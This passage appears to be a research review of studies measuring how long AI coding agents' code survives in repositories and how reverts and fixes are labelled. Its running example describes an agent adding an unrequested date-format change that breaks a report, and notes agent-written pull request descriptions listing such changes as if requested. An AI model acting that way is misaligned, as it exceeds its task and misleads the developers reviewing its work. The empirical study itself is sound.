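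Agents and people also edited different kinds of files. Test files held 35.6% of the lines from those four agents and 24.1% of people's, and developers change test lines less often. Adjusting for each file's age, its recent edits and whether it was a test file removed about a quarter of the overall gap. Weighting every line equally, instead of every pull request, changes the hazard ratio for all agents to 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), so the advantage is no longer clear. The same researchers varied nine measurement choices, including this weighting, in a later re-analysis.

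Whether code written by agents changes again seems to depend more on the file it is in than on the code itself. Rahman and colleagues trained models to predict which agent-edited files would change again. Given one file that later changed and one that didn't, a model that used only file size and recent edits ranked the pair correctly 78% of the time, compared with 70% for models that used the words in the code. The word-based models were also poor at predicting which lines would change, and choosing the longest lines worked about as well.

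These results are good evidence that agents' lines, particularly those from Codex and Copilot, did not disappear unusually fast in these projects. The evidence that they last longer is much weaker.

### Are more of the edits bug fixes?

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) covered a later period, from May 1, 2025 to May 31, 2026. They chose 182 public repositories where developers used agents regularly, and they identified agents' work by searching commits for known names, email addresses and signatures. On average, each repository had 170 agent commits and 1,861 human ones.

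The overall hazard ratio was 1.11 (0.85 to 1.45), so agents' lines may have changed a little sooner than people's, or the difference may be chance. In the raw figures, more of the agents' lines survived (75.8%, compared with 65.6% of people's), but those lines were newer on average, so developers had had less time to change them, and the raw figures also mix different projects together. The hazard ratio varied a lot between projects and tended to be higher where more pull requests merged without review.

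Xia and Miller then sorted the edits by purpose, using each commit's message and the types of files it changed. They used an AI model to classify the unclear cases. To check the results, one of the researchers labelled 100 commits by hand, and agreement was very high (Cohen's kappa was 0.94).

Sorting edits this way complicates the analysis because each line can end only once. If a formatting tool rewrites a line in March, a bug fix in April can no longer end it. Xia and Miller used a competing-risks model, which estimates how many lines end in each way while accounting for the others. Its hazard ratios can be interpreted much like ordinary ones, and a value above 1 means that the outcome is more common for agents' lines.

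| Purpose of the edit that ended the line | Hazard ratio, agents compared with people (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Bug fix | 1.45 (1.02–2.07) |
| Security fix | 1.18 (0.81–1.72) |
| Revert | 1.39 (0.55–3.49) |
| New feature | 0.71 (0.49–1.02) |
| Reorganising code | 0.75 (0.54–1.04) |
| Updating a library | 1.00 (0.77–1.31) |
| Style or formatting | 0.48 (0.33–0.68) |
| Build or configuration | 0.58 (0.34–0.99) |
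| Merge, release or version number | 0.28 (0.16–0.51) |

Agents' lines ended in bug fixes more often, but in formatting and release work less often. These differences partly cancel out, so the overall ratio is close to 1. An ordinary Cox model gave a hazard ratio of 1.49 for bug fixes, security fixes and reverts together (1.05 to 2.12). The model measures the rate among lines that haven't yet ended for any reason, so the higher figure isn't just a side effect of the formatting tool changing fewer of the agents' lines.

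The gap is small in absolute terms. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed or deleted 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's, a difference of 13 lines per 1,000. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates only just excludes 1 (no difference). The interval for reverts is so wide that agents' lines could have been reverted anywhere from half as often as people's to more than three times as often.

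A line changed or deleted in a bug fix wasn't necessarily wrong, because developers often tidy the surrounding code at the same time. But Xia and Miller also compared commits without relying on commit messages, using a program that searches source code for security weaknesses. Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many warnings per changed line as people's did, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. This makes it more plausible that the extra bug fixes addressed real faults, although few of those fixes may have concerned security.

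Rahman and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they classified the commits that had modified the lines in their study. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' lines and 32.5% of those that changed people's. Part of this gap may be due to clearer messages on the commits that changed agents' lines, since 10.6% of those couldn't be classified, compared with 15.9% of the commits that changed people's lines. Among the commits that could be classified, bug fixes made up 39.8% and 38.6%, respectively. Rahman and colleagues sorted commits by keyword and didn't check the results by hand, so their labels are less reliable than Xia and Miller's.

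### Commits checked after three days, one week and three weeks

Agents did worse in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026), which had a shorter follow-up. The researchers collected about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. They sampled 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each of Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin, Google's Jules, and people. One of the researchers works at GitHub, which sells Copilot.

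They normally took the first commit in each pull request, since later ones may include a developer's corrections. For Copilot they took the second, because its first is often an empty placeholder. They then looked at the code again after three days, one week and three weeks, using three measures:

- The survival rate is the share of added lines whose text is unchanged.
- The churn rate is the number of lines that later commits added or changed in the same files, divided by the total number of changed lines.
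- The deletion rate is the number of original lines that later commits removed, divided by the same total.

After three days, nearly half of human commits still had every line they had added. The share was lower for each of the five agents at all three checks. The differences were statistically significant but small. In a random pair of one human commit and one agent commit, the human one was only 5 to 14 percentage points more likely than the agent one to have survived better.

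Measuring whether commits survive whole puts large commits at a disadvantage, because a single edited line counts as a failure. The median pull request in the full dataset had about 60 changed lines for people and 376 for Claude Code. If each line independently had a 1% chance of changing, 55% of 60-line commits would survive whole but only 2% of 376-line ones. Real edits come in clusters, so the effect is weaker than this, but it still favours people. Commit size can't explain the result for Codex, whose pull requests were about as large as people's.

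A line's measured lifetime also starts at the commit, which comes before the merge. Changes that a reviewer requested in the same pull request may therefore count as rework, even though the project's users never saw the original version.

The churn rate also goes up when anyone adds new code to the same file. Most human commits had a rate between 0 and 0.4, while many of Claude Code's commits had a rate between 0.8 and 1. But the code also grew more after agents' commits than after people's, so some of that churn was probably new code being added. Popescu and colleagues didn't separate bug fixes from new features or changed requirements, and they recommend that future studies do so.

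The study balanced its sample by repository popularity but didn't compare agents and people within the same repository. In the full dataset, 75% of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no stars, compared with 41% of people's. Many of these repositories are personal projects, where a developer might rewrite all the code in a weekend.

### Functions deleted after a median of three days

In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) used AIDev to track functions and classes, the named blocks that make up programs, in TypeScript, Python and Go. Those that agents added disappeared after a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those that people added.

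The medians cover only the functions that somebody removed, which were 7.33% of the agents' 7,338 and 4.10% of the people's 8,089. So about 3.7% of agents' functions, not half, were removed within three days, and more than 92% were never removed in the data. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids the mistake of leaving out the functions that survived.

The different start dates also widen the gap between the two medians. Codex, which wrote most of AIDev's agent pull requests, appeared only about 75 days before the data end, so the data can't include any of its functions that lasted longer than that before being removed. The human sample starts in January, which leaves time for much slower removals.

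Missing data probably also explains much of the difference in removal rates. AIDev has only a sample of people's pull requests, so it often won't include the one in which a person deleted a function. Pham and Ghaleb's results for whole files suggest that this problem is serious. They found a later modification for just 3.36% of the files that people had added, compared with 14.36% for agents. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues searched the full project histories until the end of 2025 and found later commits to 88% of the source files in people's pull requests.

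One documentation change to Microsoft's Azure software for Python introduced a function called send_with_run_in_executor, and another pull request removed it two days later. Pham and Ghaleb think that agents' functions disappear sooner partly because agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly. They didn't classify why the functions were removed, so their figures don't show how many were unrequested additions.

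### Who edits the files that agents create, and why

In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) studied new files instead of lines. From 100 popular repositories in AIDev, they took 508 files created by Copilot, Claude Code, Devin or Cursor and 508 created by people in the same repositories and period. They followed every file for at least six months, until January 31, 2026. They left out Codex because its commits carry developers' names.

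In the first month, agents' files received about half as many commits as people's. The gap narrowed from the fourth month onwards, and the totals were 1,543 commits for agents' files and 1,695 for people's. The mix of purposes also differed:

| Purpose of later commits | Agents' files | People's files |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 336 (21.8%) | 256 (15.1%) |
| Bug fixes | 181 (11.7%) | 284 (16.8%) |
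| Reorganising code | 219 (14.2%) | 256 (15.1%) |
| Documentation | 166 (10.8%) | 275 (16.2%) |

Both groups had the same number of files, so the counts are directly comparable. Agents' files had 36% fewer bug-fix commits, which is the opposite of what Xia and Miller found for lines. An automatic classifier labeled each commit's purpose, and only about 78% of its labels are correct, so some of these commits are probably in the wrong row.

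Counting commits to a file is an imprecise way to measure what happens to an agent's code, because a later commit may edit lines that someone else has added since. Kraishan's churn measure, which counts commits to the most-edited file in a pull request, has the same weakness. This weakness matters less in the study by Sawada and colleagues, because the files initially contained only the agent's code.

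Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83.2% of the later commits to agents' files. In their re-analysis, Rahman and colleagues found a similar share, 87.7%, among commits that modified agents' lines. But Xia and Miller found that agents themselves changed nearly half of the agent-written lines that were later changed. The results differ partly because Xia and Miller counted lines, while the others counted commits. If an agent rewrites 2,000 lines in one commit, Xia and Miller count 2,000 changes and the others count one. Xia and Miller's data also run until May 2026, by which time agents may have been doing more of the maintenance. The 83.2% is probably too high, because Sawada and colleagues recognised agents by their account names and would have counted Codex's commits as human.

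Sawada and colleagues warn that code that is rarely edited isn't necessarily good. Developers may avoid a file because they find it hard to understand, or nobody may be using it. They also suggest that agents' files receive more new features because the original versions didn't cover everything the project needed. That is possible, but their data can't show whether the agent left a feature out or somebody thought of it later.

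## Why do studies of line survival disagree?

The studies disagree largely because their results depend on how researchers follow lines, count them and calculate uncertainty. In a November 2026 re-analysis, Rahman and colleagues remeasured the lines from their earlier survival study in many different ways. For Copilot and similar agents, the size of the result changed but its direction hardly ever did. Devin's code could appear to last longer than people's code, less long or no differently, depending on the method.

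The researchers started with 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in the same 215 repositories. They then ran 88 analyses, one for each workable combination of choices, a method called a specification curve. Half of the analyses compare people's lines with Devin's, and the other half compare them with the combined lines of Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which the researchers call human-supervised agents.

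In an earlier exercise of this kind, *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), Cassee and Feldt identified nine decisions that the researchers in one published study of software repositories could reasonably have made differently. They ran all 3,072 combinations of those choices on the original data. Fewer than 0.2% reproduced the published result, according to Rahman and colleagues.

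### Following a line by number or by identity

A program that tracks lines by number can record modifications that never happened. Suppose line 40 of a file comes from a pull request, and someone later inserts two lines at the top of the file. The original line is now line 42, so a program that checks line 40 finds different code and records a modification. Tracking the line itself instead of its number avoids this mistake. Git's blame command can do this when run in reverse. It starts from the merge and reports the last commit in which the line still existed, even if the line moved or someone renamed the file.

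Rahman and colleagues tried both methods on the same 276,314 lines. When they tracked lines by number, 64.5% of people's lines and 63.8% of Devin's counted as modified. When they tracked lines by identity, the shares were 29.0% and 34.9%. Switching from number to identity raised Devin's hazard ratio from 0.99 to 1.29, though chance could explain either figure. The ratio for the human-supervised agents fell from 0.77 to 0.67.

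One of the researchers then checked 300 lines by hand. Only 35.9% of the modifications recorded by tracking line numbers had happened, compared with 98.7% of those recorded by tracking line identity. But identity tracking missed about 7% of the modified lines, often because the same file contained an identical line.

Tracking lines by number is therefore a mistake, but it explains little of the disagreement described so far, because Xia and Miller updated each line's position after every edit, and Popescu and colleagues compared the text of the lines.

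### Leaving out copied and generated files

The earlier study left out copied third-party libraries and automatically generated files because projects often replace them in bulk. Rahman and colleagues used file paths to identify 205,180 such lines. People's pull requests contained 96% of them, mostly in a single file.

With these lines included, developers had modified 46.5% of people's lines but only 20% to 22% of agents', and the hazard ratios were 0.38 for the human-supervised agents and 0.39 for Devin. After the researchers removed these and another 4,102 generated lines, the modified share of people's lines fell to 25.0% and the ratios rose to 0.89 and 0.90. A study that kept the generated files could have reported, mainly because of one file, that people's code changes at more than twice the rate of agents' code.

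### Counting by line or by pull request

In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues illustrated how much this choice can matter with an example of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody changes. The share of code modified is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every pull request counts equally.

Devin's real data are almost as lopsided, because about two fifths of the lines come from a single pull request to a project called pdfme. Developers modified only 4.8% of those lines, compared with 37.5% of the lines outside Devin's five largest pull requests. The table shows the hazard ratios from different ways of counting.

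| What counts equally | Human-supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Every line | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Every pull request | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Every block of consecutive added lines | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| Every line, without the large pdfme pull request | – | 1.42 |

Among the Devin figures, only 1.56 differs from 1 by more than chance could plausibly explain. All of these ways of counting are valid. Counting lines shows what happened to most of the code, while counting pull requests shows what happens to a typical contribution.

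Excluding pull requests with less than eight months of follow-up had a similar effect. It removed 61.7% of Devin's lines, including the pdfme ones, and raised Devin's ratio from 0.90 to 1.70. When the researchers followed the remaining pull requests for only 150 days, the ratio was 1.72, so the rise came from which pull requests remained, not from watching them for longer.

Choosing a period after seeing the results is even riskier. In the first week after a merge, Devin's lines changed sooner than people's in the same repositories, with a hazard ratio of 1.72 (p = 0.007). But the researchers had picked that week after looking at the curves. They then repeated the analysis five times, choosing the period using half of the repositories and testing it on the other half, and the effect never reappeared.

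### Deciding what counts as a modification

Most studies count any change to a line, even if a formatting tool only adjusted the spacing. Whitespace was the only difference in 18.8% of the edits that changed a line's content. Rahman and colleagues therefore tried a stricter definition, which counts a change only if it alters the structure of the surrounding function, for example by adding a condition. Renaming a variable or replacing one number with another doesn't count.

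In one project, a commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines so that an automated check would pass. All 128 edits count as modifications under the usual definition, but only 17 do under the stricter one. Superficial edits like these made up 14.2% of the classifiable modifications to Devin's lines, compared with 5.8% for lines written by people.

The stricter definition never reversed a result. Within repositories, it lowered the hazard ratio for the human-supervised agents from 0.81, which could be due to chance, to 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.92). But it isn't a better measure of faults. If the date format in pull request 412 was a single value in the code, the stricter definition would ignore the repair of the most harmful mistake, because restoring the old format would leave the code's structure unchanged.

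### Comparing across or within repositories

Different agents work in different projects. Of the 215 repositories, 150 had code from the human-supervised agents and 31 had code from Devin, but only 10 had both. The repositories with Devin's code also had more contributors, with a median of 9 compared with 4 in the others.

In the 31 repositories with code from both Devin and people, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.62 when all the lines are pooled and 1.06 when lines are compared only with others in the same repository. The second method is fairer but uses little data. Rahman and colleagues estimate that it could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third of the human rate or more than three times that rate.

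### Why lines from one repository are not independent

One decision can change thousands of lines of code, so lines don't each add separate information, as most basic statistical methods assume. Deleting a file removes all its lines at once, and such deletions account for 28% of the modifications to people's lines in the re-analysis. In the wandb/weave repository, developers modified 93.2% of people's 296 lines and 17.2% of the human-supervised agents' 332. In lyqht/mini-qr, the pattern was reversed: developers modified 1.3% of people's 1,068 lines and 73.3% of the agents' 30. Neither project is strong evidence about people or agents in general, however many lines it has.

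The design effect measures how much information this costs:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of lines per repository and ρ is the correlation between lines in the same repository. If all 215 repositories were the same size and the correlation were only 0.01, each repository would have about 3,970 lines and the design effect would be about 41. The 854,139 lines would then carry as much information as about 21,000 independent ones, so confidence intervals should be about 6.4 times wider (the square root of 41).

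The real correction was much larger. Rahman and colleagues clustered standard errors by repository, which allows for lines in the same repository changing together. For Devin, this raised the standard error from 0.008 to 0.38 and widened the confidence interval around the hazard ratio of 0.90 from 0.88–0.91 to 0.43–1.89. By a rough calculation, the 466,390 lines in that comparison carried as much information as about 200 independent lines, or roughly one per repository.

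### What the 88 analyses found

The table shows the number of results with and without this correction. "Longer" means that agents' lines clearly lasted longer than people's, and "sooner" means that developers clearly modified agents' lines sooner than people's.

| Agents and comparison | Lines treated as independent: longer / unclear / sooner | Errors clustered by repository: longer / unclear / sooner |
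|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised, across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Human-supervised, within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

For the human-supervised agents, 42 of the 44 hazard ratios were below 1, but only 24 were clearly below 1 after the correction. For Devin, the number of analyses across repositories that found shorter-lived code fell from 15 of 22 to 3.

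The 88 analyses reuse the same lines, so their results aren't independent. To see how many clear results chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled the labels showing who wrote each pull request and repeated the analyses 500 times. The shuffled data rarely produced as many "longer" results as the human-supervised agents had (p = 0.008 in both comparisons), but they often produced three or more "sooner" results for Devin (p = 0.35). In addition, 32 of the 88 analyses are poorly designed because they include the copied and generated files. Without those 32 analyses, 15 of the 28 for human-supervised agents still found longer-lasting code, while 27 of the 28 for Devin were unclear.

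The advantage of the human-supervised agents comes mainly from Copilot, whose lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 within repositories (0.46 to 0.95). Codex's ratio was 0.83, but this could be due to chance. Cursor's was 0.38, compared with 1.81 in the earlier study, which gave every pull request equal weight. Neither Cursor figure is reliable, because there were only 44 pull requests from Cursor.

### Five published designs on the same data

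Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of five other studies to their own lines, as closely as the data allowed.

| Study | Original result | Result on these lines |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Hazard ratio of 1.11, no clear difference | 0.92, no clear difference |
| Popescu and colleagues | Lines from all five agents lasted less long than people's | After three weeks, Claude Code, Devin and Cursor had lower survival than people, Codex and Copilot higher |
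| Kraishan | Less churn than people for Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor | Slightly less for Copilot and Codex, slightly more for the other three |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 1.62 times the human odds of a verified fix | 0.86 times the human odds of any modification within 30 days, which could be chance |
| Sawada and colleagues | People made 83.2% of later commits to agents' files | 88.2% |

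The methods of Kraishan and of Popescu and colleagues had both produced differences between agents, but nearly all of these disappeared when agents and people were compared within the same repositories. The exception was that Copilot's lines still lasted longer than people's under Popescu and colleagues' method.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that changing a single choice alters the headline result of every study design, which overstates their evidence. Xia and Miller's overall finding held up in the re-analysis, and only their result on bug fixes changed, because it depends on how researchers label commits. The re-analysis couldn't test Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' finding because most modifications aren't fixes. It provides stronger evidence that differences between individual agents are sensitive to such choices.

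### Do people or agents maintain agents' code?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents opened most of the fixes to their own changes, while Sawada and colleagues found that people did most of the later work on agents' files. The re-analysis supports Sawada and colleagues. People made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' lines, or 83.7% if commits that list an agent as co-author are counted as the agent's. Both figures probably count some of Codex's commits as people's.

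When an agent did modify agent-written code, it had usually written that code itself. Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits that modified Devin's lines. So the original agent can do nearly all of the agents' follow-up work and still do only a small share of all follow-up work.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether different counting methods could explain why the studies disagree. Agents' share was highest among pull requests that modified Devin's lines within seven days, at only 29.9%. Within 30 days, the period that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used, agents made 25.5% of the pull requests that modified Devin's lines and 13.3% of those that modified lines by human-supervised agents. The re-analysis suggests that the remaining gap arises because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only fixes. For that to be true, agents would have to do a much larger share of the fixes than of other work.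 But when language models labelled the commits by purpose, agents' edits were no more likely than people's to be bug fixes, although simple keyword rules suggested that they were.

A more likely explanation is that AIDev lacks many of the fixes people wrote, whereas the re-analysis searched each project's main history. People opened 72 of the 263 verified fixes. If AIDev contained only one in eight of the fixes people wrote, the total written by people would be 576, and the agents' share of all fixes would fall from 73% to 25%.

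Xia and Miller found a much higher share for agents, close to half even among bug fixes, which is harder to explain. The gap may reflect their later data and their choice of projects that used agents regularly. Their counting of lines rather than commits is a less likely cause, because counting lines in the re-analysis lowered the agents' share, to 9.8% for the human-supervised agents and 5.7% for Devin.

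Some of this follow-up work continues earlier work rather than maintaining it. Devin modified its own lines a median of 2.8 days after the merge, and 14 of 20 sampled commits continued the original task or a series of similar ones. Copilot's median was 42 days, and 6 of its 20 sampled commits did so. In a study that lasts a week, most of Devin's changes to its own lines may therefore be Devin finishing its work.

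### How to judge a new study

Rahman and colleagues end with a ten-point checklist for researchers. A reader can check several of the points without access to the data:

- The study should compare agents and people within the same repositories, and report how many repositories have code from both. With only a few dozen, "no difference" may mean that the study could detect only very large ones.
- It should cluster its errors by repository. A very narrow confidence interval based on hundreds of thousands of lines is a warning sign.
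- It should remove copied and generated files, and give results both by line and by pull request. It should also report how much of the code comes from the largest pull requests.
- It should state how long it followed the code and which pull requests that requirement excluded.
- If it claims that agents or people do most of the maintenance, it should specify whether the percentage refers to fixes, commits, lines or pull requests, and over what period.

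## How is the cause of a revert or fix decided, and how reliable is the label?

Finding a revert or fix is easier than establishing what caused it. Researchers can often learn what went wrong, and sometimes which lines caused the problem. To show that the agent added those lines without being asked, they also need the original request, which public repositories often lack. For broader categories, such as "bug fix" or "new feature", labels from language models match human labels about as well as different people's labels match each other, while labels from simple keyword rules do much worse.

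### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists the evidence a person or model can use, roughly from weakest to strongest, and applies it to the revert of pull request 412.

| Evidence | In the export example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords in the message | "breaks" | Probably a defect |
| The stated reason | "breaks nightly report" | The overnight report failed |
| A linked issue or discussion | A bug report about the failure, if anyone filed one | When the report failed, and perhaps why |
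| The code removed | The JSON option, the day-2 repair and the date change | The fault is somewhere in these lines |
| A comparison with the relanded version | The JSON option returns but the date change does not | The date change broke the report |
| The original request | Add a JSON option to the export command | Nobody asked for the date change |

Keywords in commit messages are weak evidence because developers use the same words for many kinds of work. *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019) rechecked 197 commits that an automated process had counted as bug fixes in a well-known study of programming languages. Three developers found that 71 of them had nothing to do with bugs. One of the 71 had the message "some fixes on comments" and changed only comments.

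A stated reason is better, but developers often don't give one. In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022), only about 56% of messages from five open-source projects explained both what had changed and why. Even an accurate reason may describe only the symptom, as in an Android revert whose author wrote that the reverted change made YouTube crash on launch.

Linked issues contain more detail, but their categories are unreliable. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, read 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects and found that 33.8% of those filed as bugs were something else, such as requests for features or improvements. In one case, a user complained that the Tomcat web server ignored a setting, and the developers responded by correcting the setting's spelling in the documentation. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) did the same for 11,295 bug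 reports and found a median error rate of 42.3%. Developers also sometimes file bug fixes as improvements, according to *Boosting Automatic Commit Classification Into Maintenance Activities By Utilizing Source Code Changes* (2017).

Herzig and colleagues suspect that reports are miscategorized mainly because users and developers see problems differently. The person who files a report chooses its category, often without knowing how the program works, and tends to call anything unexpected a bug. Developers rarely correct the category afterwards. Unrequested additions can therefore be labeled as bugs even when the code does exactly what the agent intended. For example, a user who gets dates in a new format will probably report a bug.

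The code that a revert removes narrows the search for the cause but often includes harmless lines. A relanded version can separate these from the faulty ones if researchers compare it with the code as it stood just before the revert. For example, the relanded version of change 412 differs from the original only in omitting the date change and correcting the quotation marks. The quotation marks were already correct when the report failed on day 6, so only the date change can explain the failure.

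### Why the request is needed

The relanding on day 7 shows that the date change caused trouble, but it doesn't show whether anyone had asked for that change. If the developer had told the agent to add a JSON option and switch to international dates, the code, the failed report, the revert and the relanding could all have been the same. The agent would then have been following instructions, and the mistake would have been in the request or in a script that could read only one date format.

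Public repositories often don't include the developer's request because it was made in a private session with the agent. The pull request's description is a poor substitute if the agent wrote it, since it may list a change the task didn't mention, such as a new date format, next to the JSON option the developer asked for, as if both were requested. An issue assigned to the agent is better evidence, although the developer may have added instructions elsewhere. Researchers also need to check for standing instructions in files such as CLAUDE.md. If such a file required international dates throughout the project, the date change was requested even though the task didn't mention it.

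*Between the Commits* (2026) used agent session transcripts to study why commits were made in a codebase written entirely by AI. The researchers found the command that made each commit, then used the user's instructions and the agent's responses and actions to work out what had led to it. This let them distinguish, for example, a commit prompted by a failed test from one made proactively, which they could only have guessed from the public history.

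Even a complete request leaves room for judgement, because experienced programmers can disagree about what a JSON option needs.

### Symptom, content and reason

The message on the day-6 revert suggests that the cause was a defect, while the relanded version and the request together suggest that it was an unrequested addition. Both labels are correct, but they describe the same event at different levels.

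| Level | Repair on day 2 | Revert on day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom: what failed? | Other programs couldn't read the exported file | The nightly report failed |
| Faulty content: which code caused it? | The code that writes quotation marks | The new default date format |
| Reason: why was that code there? | The JSON option needed it, but the agent got it wrong | The agent added it without being asked |

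A study that classifies symptoms will count both events as bugs, while one that classifies reasons will count one missing or broken part and one unrequested addition. The two studies could report very different shares for the same set of reverts and both be correct. Some unrequested additions have no symptom, such as a harmless extra option that a developer removes because nobody wants to maintain it.

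### When one label doesn't fit

Reverting a feature that is no longer wanted can look just like reverting one that was never requested. Shimagaki and colleagues asked developers at Sony Mobile about 81 reverts, and the answers matched the researchers' interpretation in 71 cases. The other answers showed that the category "requirement change" was too broad. It covered both features that were no longer wanted and code that had become unsuitable because a different team had changed its design. The researchers replaced the category with more specific ones, which changed the labels of 129 Sony reverts.

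Sometimes a change is reverted because of a fault in another component. Developers of Gerrit, the code-review tool, removed a feature because it didn't work with an older version of a library that was about to replace the current one. At Sony, incompatible updates to outside code caused 89% of the reverts classified as "obsolete solution" in one project and 78% in the other. Blaming the reverted change in these cases would be misleading, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

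During an outage, a team may revert several recent changes before it knows which one caused it. One of the Android messages describes a "temporary revert while we investigate". If the team later relands a change without modifying it and the failure doesn't return, the change was probably harmless, unless someone has fixed another component in the meantime.

A revert can also have more than one cause. If nobody had repaired the quotation marks on day 2, the day-6 revert would have removed both a broken part and an unrequested addition, and a single label would have recorded only one of these causes.

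Empty commit messages are the most common obstacle to deciding why a change was reverted. When Shimagaki and colleagues read the code-review discussions as well as the messages, the share of Android reverts they could classify rose only from 24% to 30%. In one discussion, a developer could no longer remember why a change had been reverted, and a colleague replied that this was why reverts need comments.

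### Commits with several purposes

Researchers call a commit "tangled" if it mixes changes with different purposes, as number 412 did. Bug fixes are often tangled too, so the lines changed in a fix don't reliably show what was wrong.

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, examined 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. Four people labelled every changed line, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Only 25.1% of the changed lines helped to fix the bug, while 39.6% were changes to tests and 14.0% were documentation. In production code, which excludes tests and examples, 49.2% of the changed lines helped to fix the bug.

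On 14.3% of the production lines, no three of the four labellers chose the same label, mostly because they disagreed about whether a change was part of the fix or unrelated to it. Herbold and colleagues estimated that people accidentally chose the wrong label for about 7.9% of lines. If four people each made independent errors at that rate, they would fail to reach a majority of three on only about 3% of lines (6 × 0.079² × 0.921² ≈ 0.03). Most of the disagreements were therefore real differences of opinion. Deciding whether a requested feature needed a particular edit involves a similar judgement.

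In an earlier study summarised by Herbold and colleagues, Herzig and Zeller couldn't tell whether 2,498 of 3,047 bug fixes were tangled. Herbold and colleagues warn that leaving out such cases biases the rest towards changes that are easy to untangle. Leaving out unexplained reverts probably causes a similar bias, since a developer who understood the fault is more likely to have explained it.

Small commits are less likely to serve more than one purpose, but some still do. In *An Empirical Study of Token-based Micro Commits* (2024), 57 of 400 very small commits (14%) served more than one purpose. In the AI-written codebase studied in *Between the Commits*, 14 of 210 commits (7%) combined several changes.

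### How well labellers agree

In their November 2026 re-analysis, Rahman and colleagues compared several ways of labelling the 5,303 commits that first modified the lines in their data. The four labels were fixing a defect, improving existing code, adding or adapting functionality, and preventing future problems. One researcher labelled 618 of the commits by hand without seeing the automatic labels.

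The keyword rules first looked for standard prefixes such as "fix:", then tried 86 text patterns, starting with those for defects. The three language models received the message, the list of changed files and the code changes. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of commits on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. The models' majority label matched the human label for about 81% of commits. Roughly 34% would have matched by chance, so κ was (0.81 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34), or about 0.71.

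| Labeller | Agreement with the human labels (κ) |
|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.38 |
| Each language model | 0.69–0.71 |
| The models' labels combined | 0.71–0.72 |
| Each language model, given only the message | 0.68–0.74 |
| A second person, on 100 of the commits | 0.68 |

On a widely used scale, 0.38 is "fair" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' two labellers reached 0.77 on the narrower question of whether a later pull request directly fixed an earlier one.

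The models did as well with the message alone as with the code, which is convenient for researchers. But this suggests that the models would have trouble labelling number 412. A message about a broken report points to a bug, and the code doesn't show what the developer had asked for.

The three models also made many of the same mistakes. All three chose the same label for 521 of the 618 commits, and that label matched the human one 86% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority label matched only 54% of the time. Human labelling is therefore most useful for the split votes.

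All four labels describe the purpose of the later commit, not why the original code was added, so none of this measures how reliably anyone can recognise an unrequested addition. The models were also told to choose the main purpose and ignore incidental ones, so a small unwanted edit inside a large change could easily be missing from the results.

### How the labels changed the conclusion about Devin

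Rahman and colleagues used each set of labels to test whether developers modified Devin's code for different purposes than they modified people's code. The p-values in the table apply to the whole mix of purposes.

| Labeller | Defect fixes: Devin's code, people's code | New or adapted functionality: Devin's code, people's code | Difference in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 30.6%, 34.2% | 36.0%, 28.7% | Clear (p < 0.001) |
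| Majority vote of the models | 23.3%, 22.5% | 48.8%, 50.1% | None detected (p = 0.93) |
| Human labels, weighted to match all the commits | 19.3%, 21.1% | 46.3%, 41.8% | None detected (p = 0.37) |

A study that used only keywords would have concluded that Devin's code needed fewer defect fixes and more work on functionality. The keyword rules labelled too many commits as defect fixes, including 584 that all three models assigned to the same other category, either improvements or functionality. Only 57 commits went the other way, with all three models assigning them to defect fixes and the keyword rules to one of those two categories.

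Keyword errors can also affect the results for agents and people differently. In an early version of the researchers' rules, the pattern "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to commits. With this error, preventive work appeared to make up 29.7% of the commits that modified agents' code and 18.8% of those that modified people's code.

In the re-run of Xia and Miller's design, the hazard ratio for defect fixes also changed with the choice of labels. It was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, although chance could explain either result.

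Small sets of human labels can also mislead. In the hand-labelled sample, defect fixes made up 28.1% of the commits that modified code written by Copilot and the other human-supervised agents, compared with 21.1% for code written by people. The models' labels for the thousands of commits without human labels showed almost no gap.

### Why rare causes are easy to overestimate

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reverts (5%) removed unrequested additions. A labeller correctly identifies 90% of these, but also wrongly flags 10% of the others:

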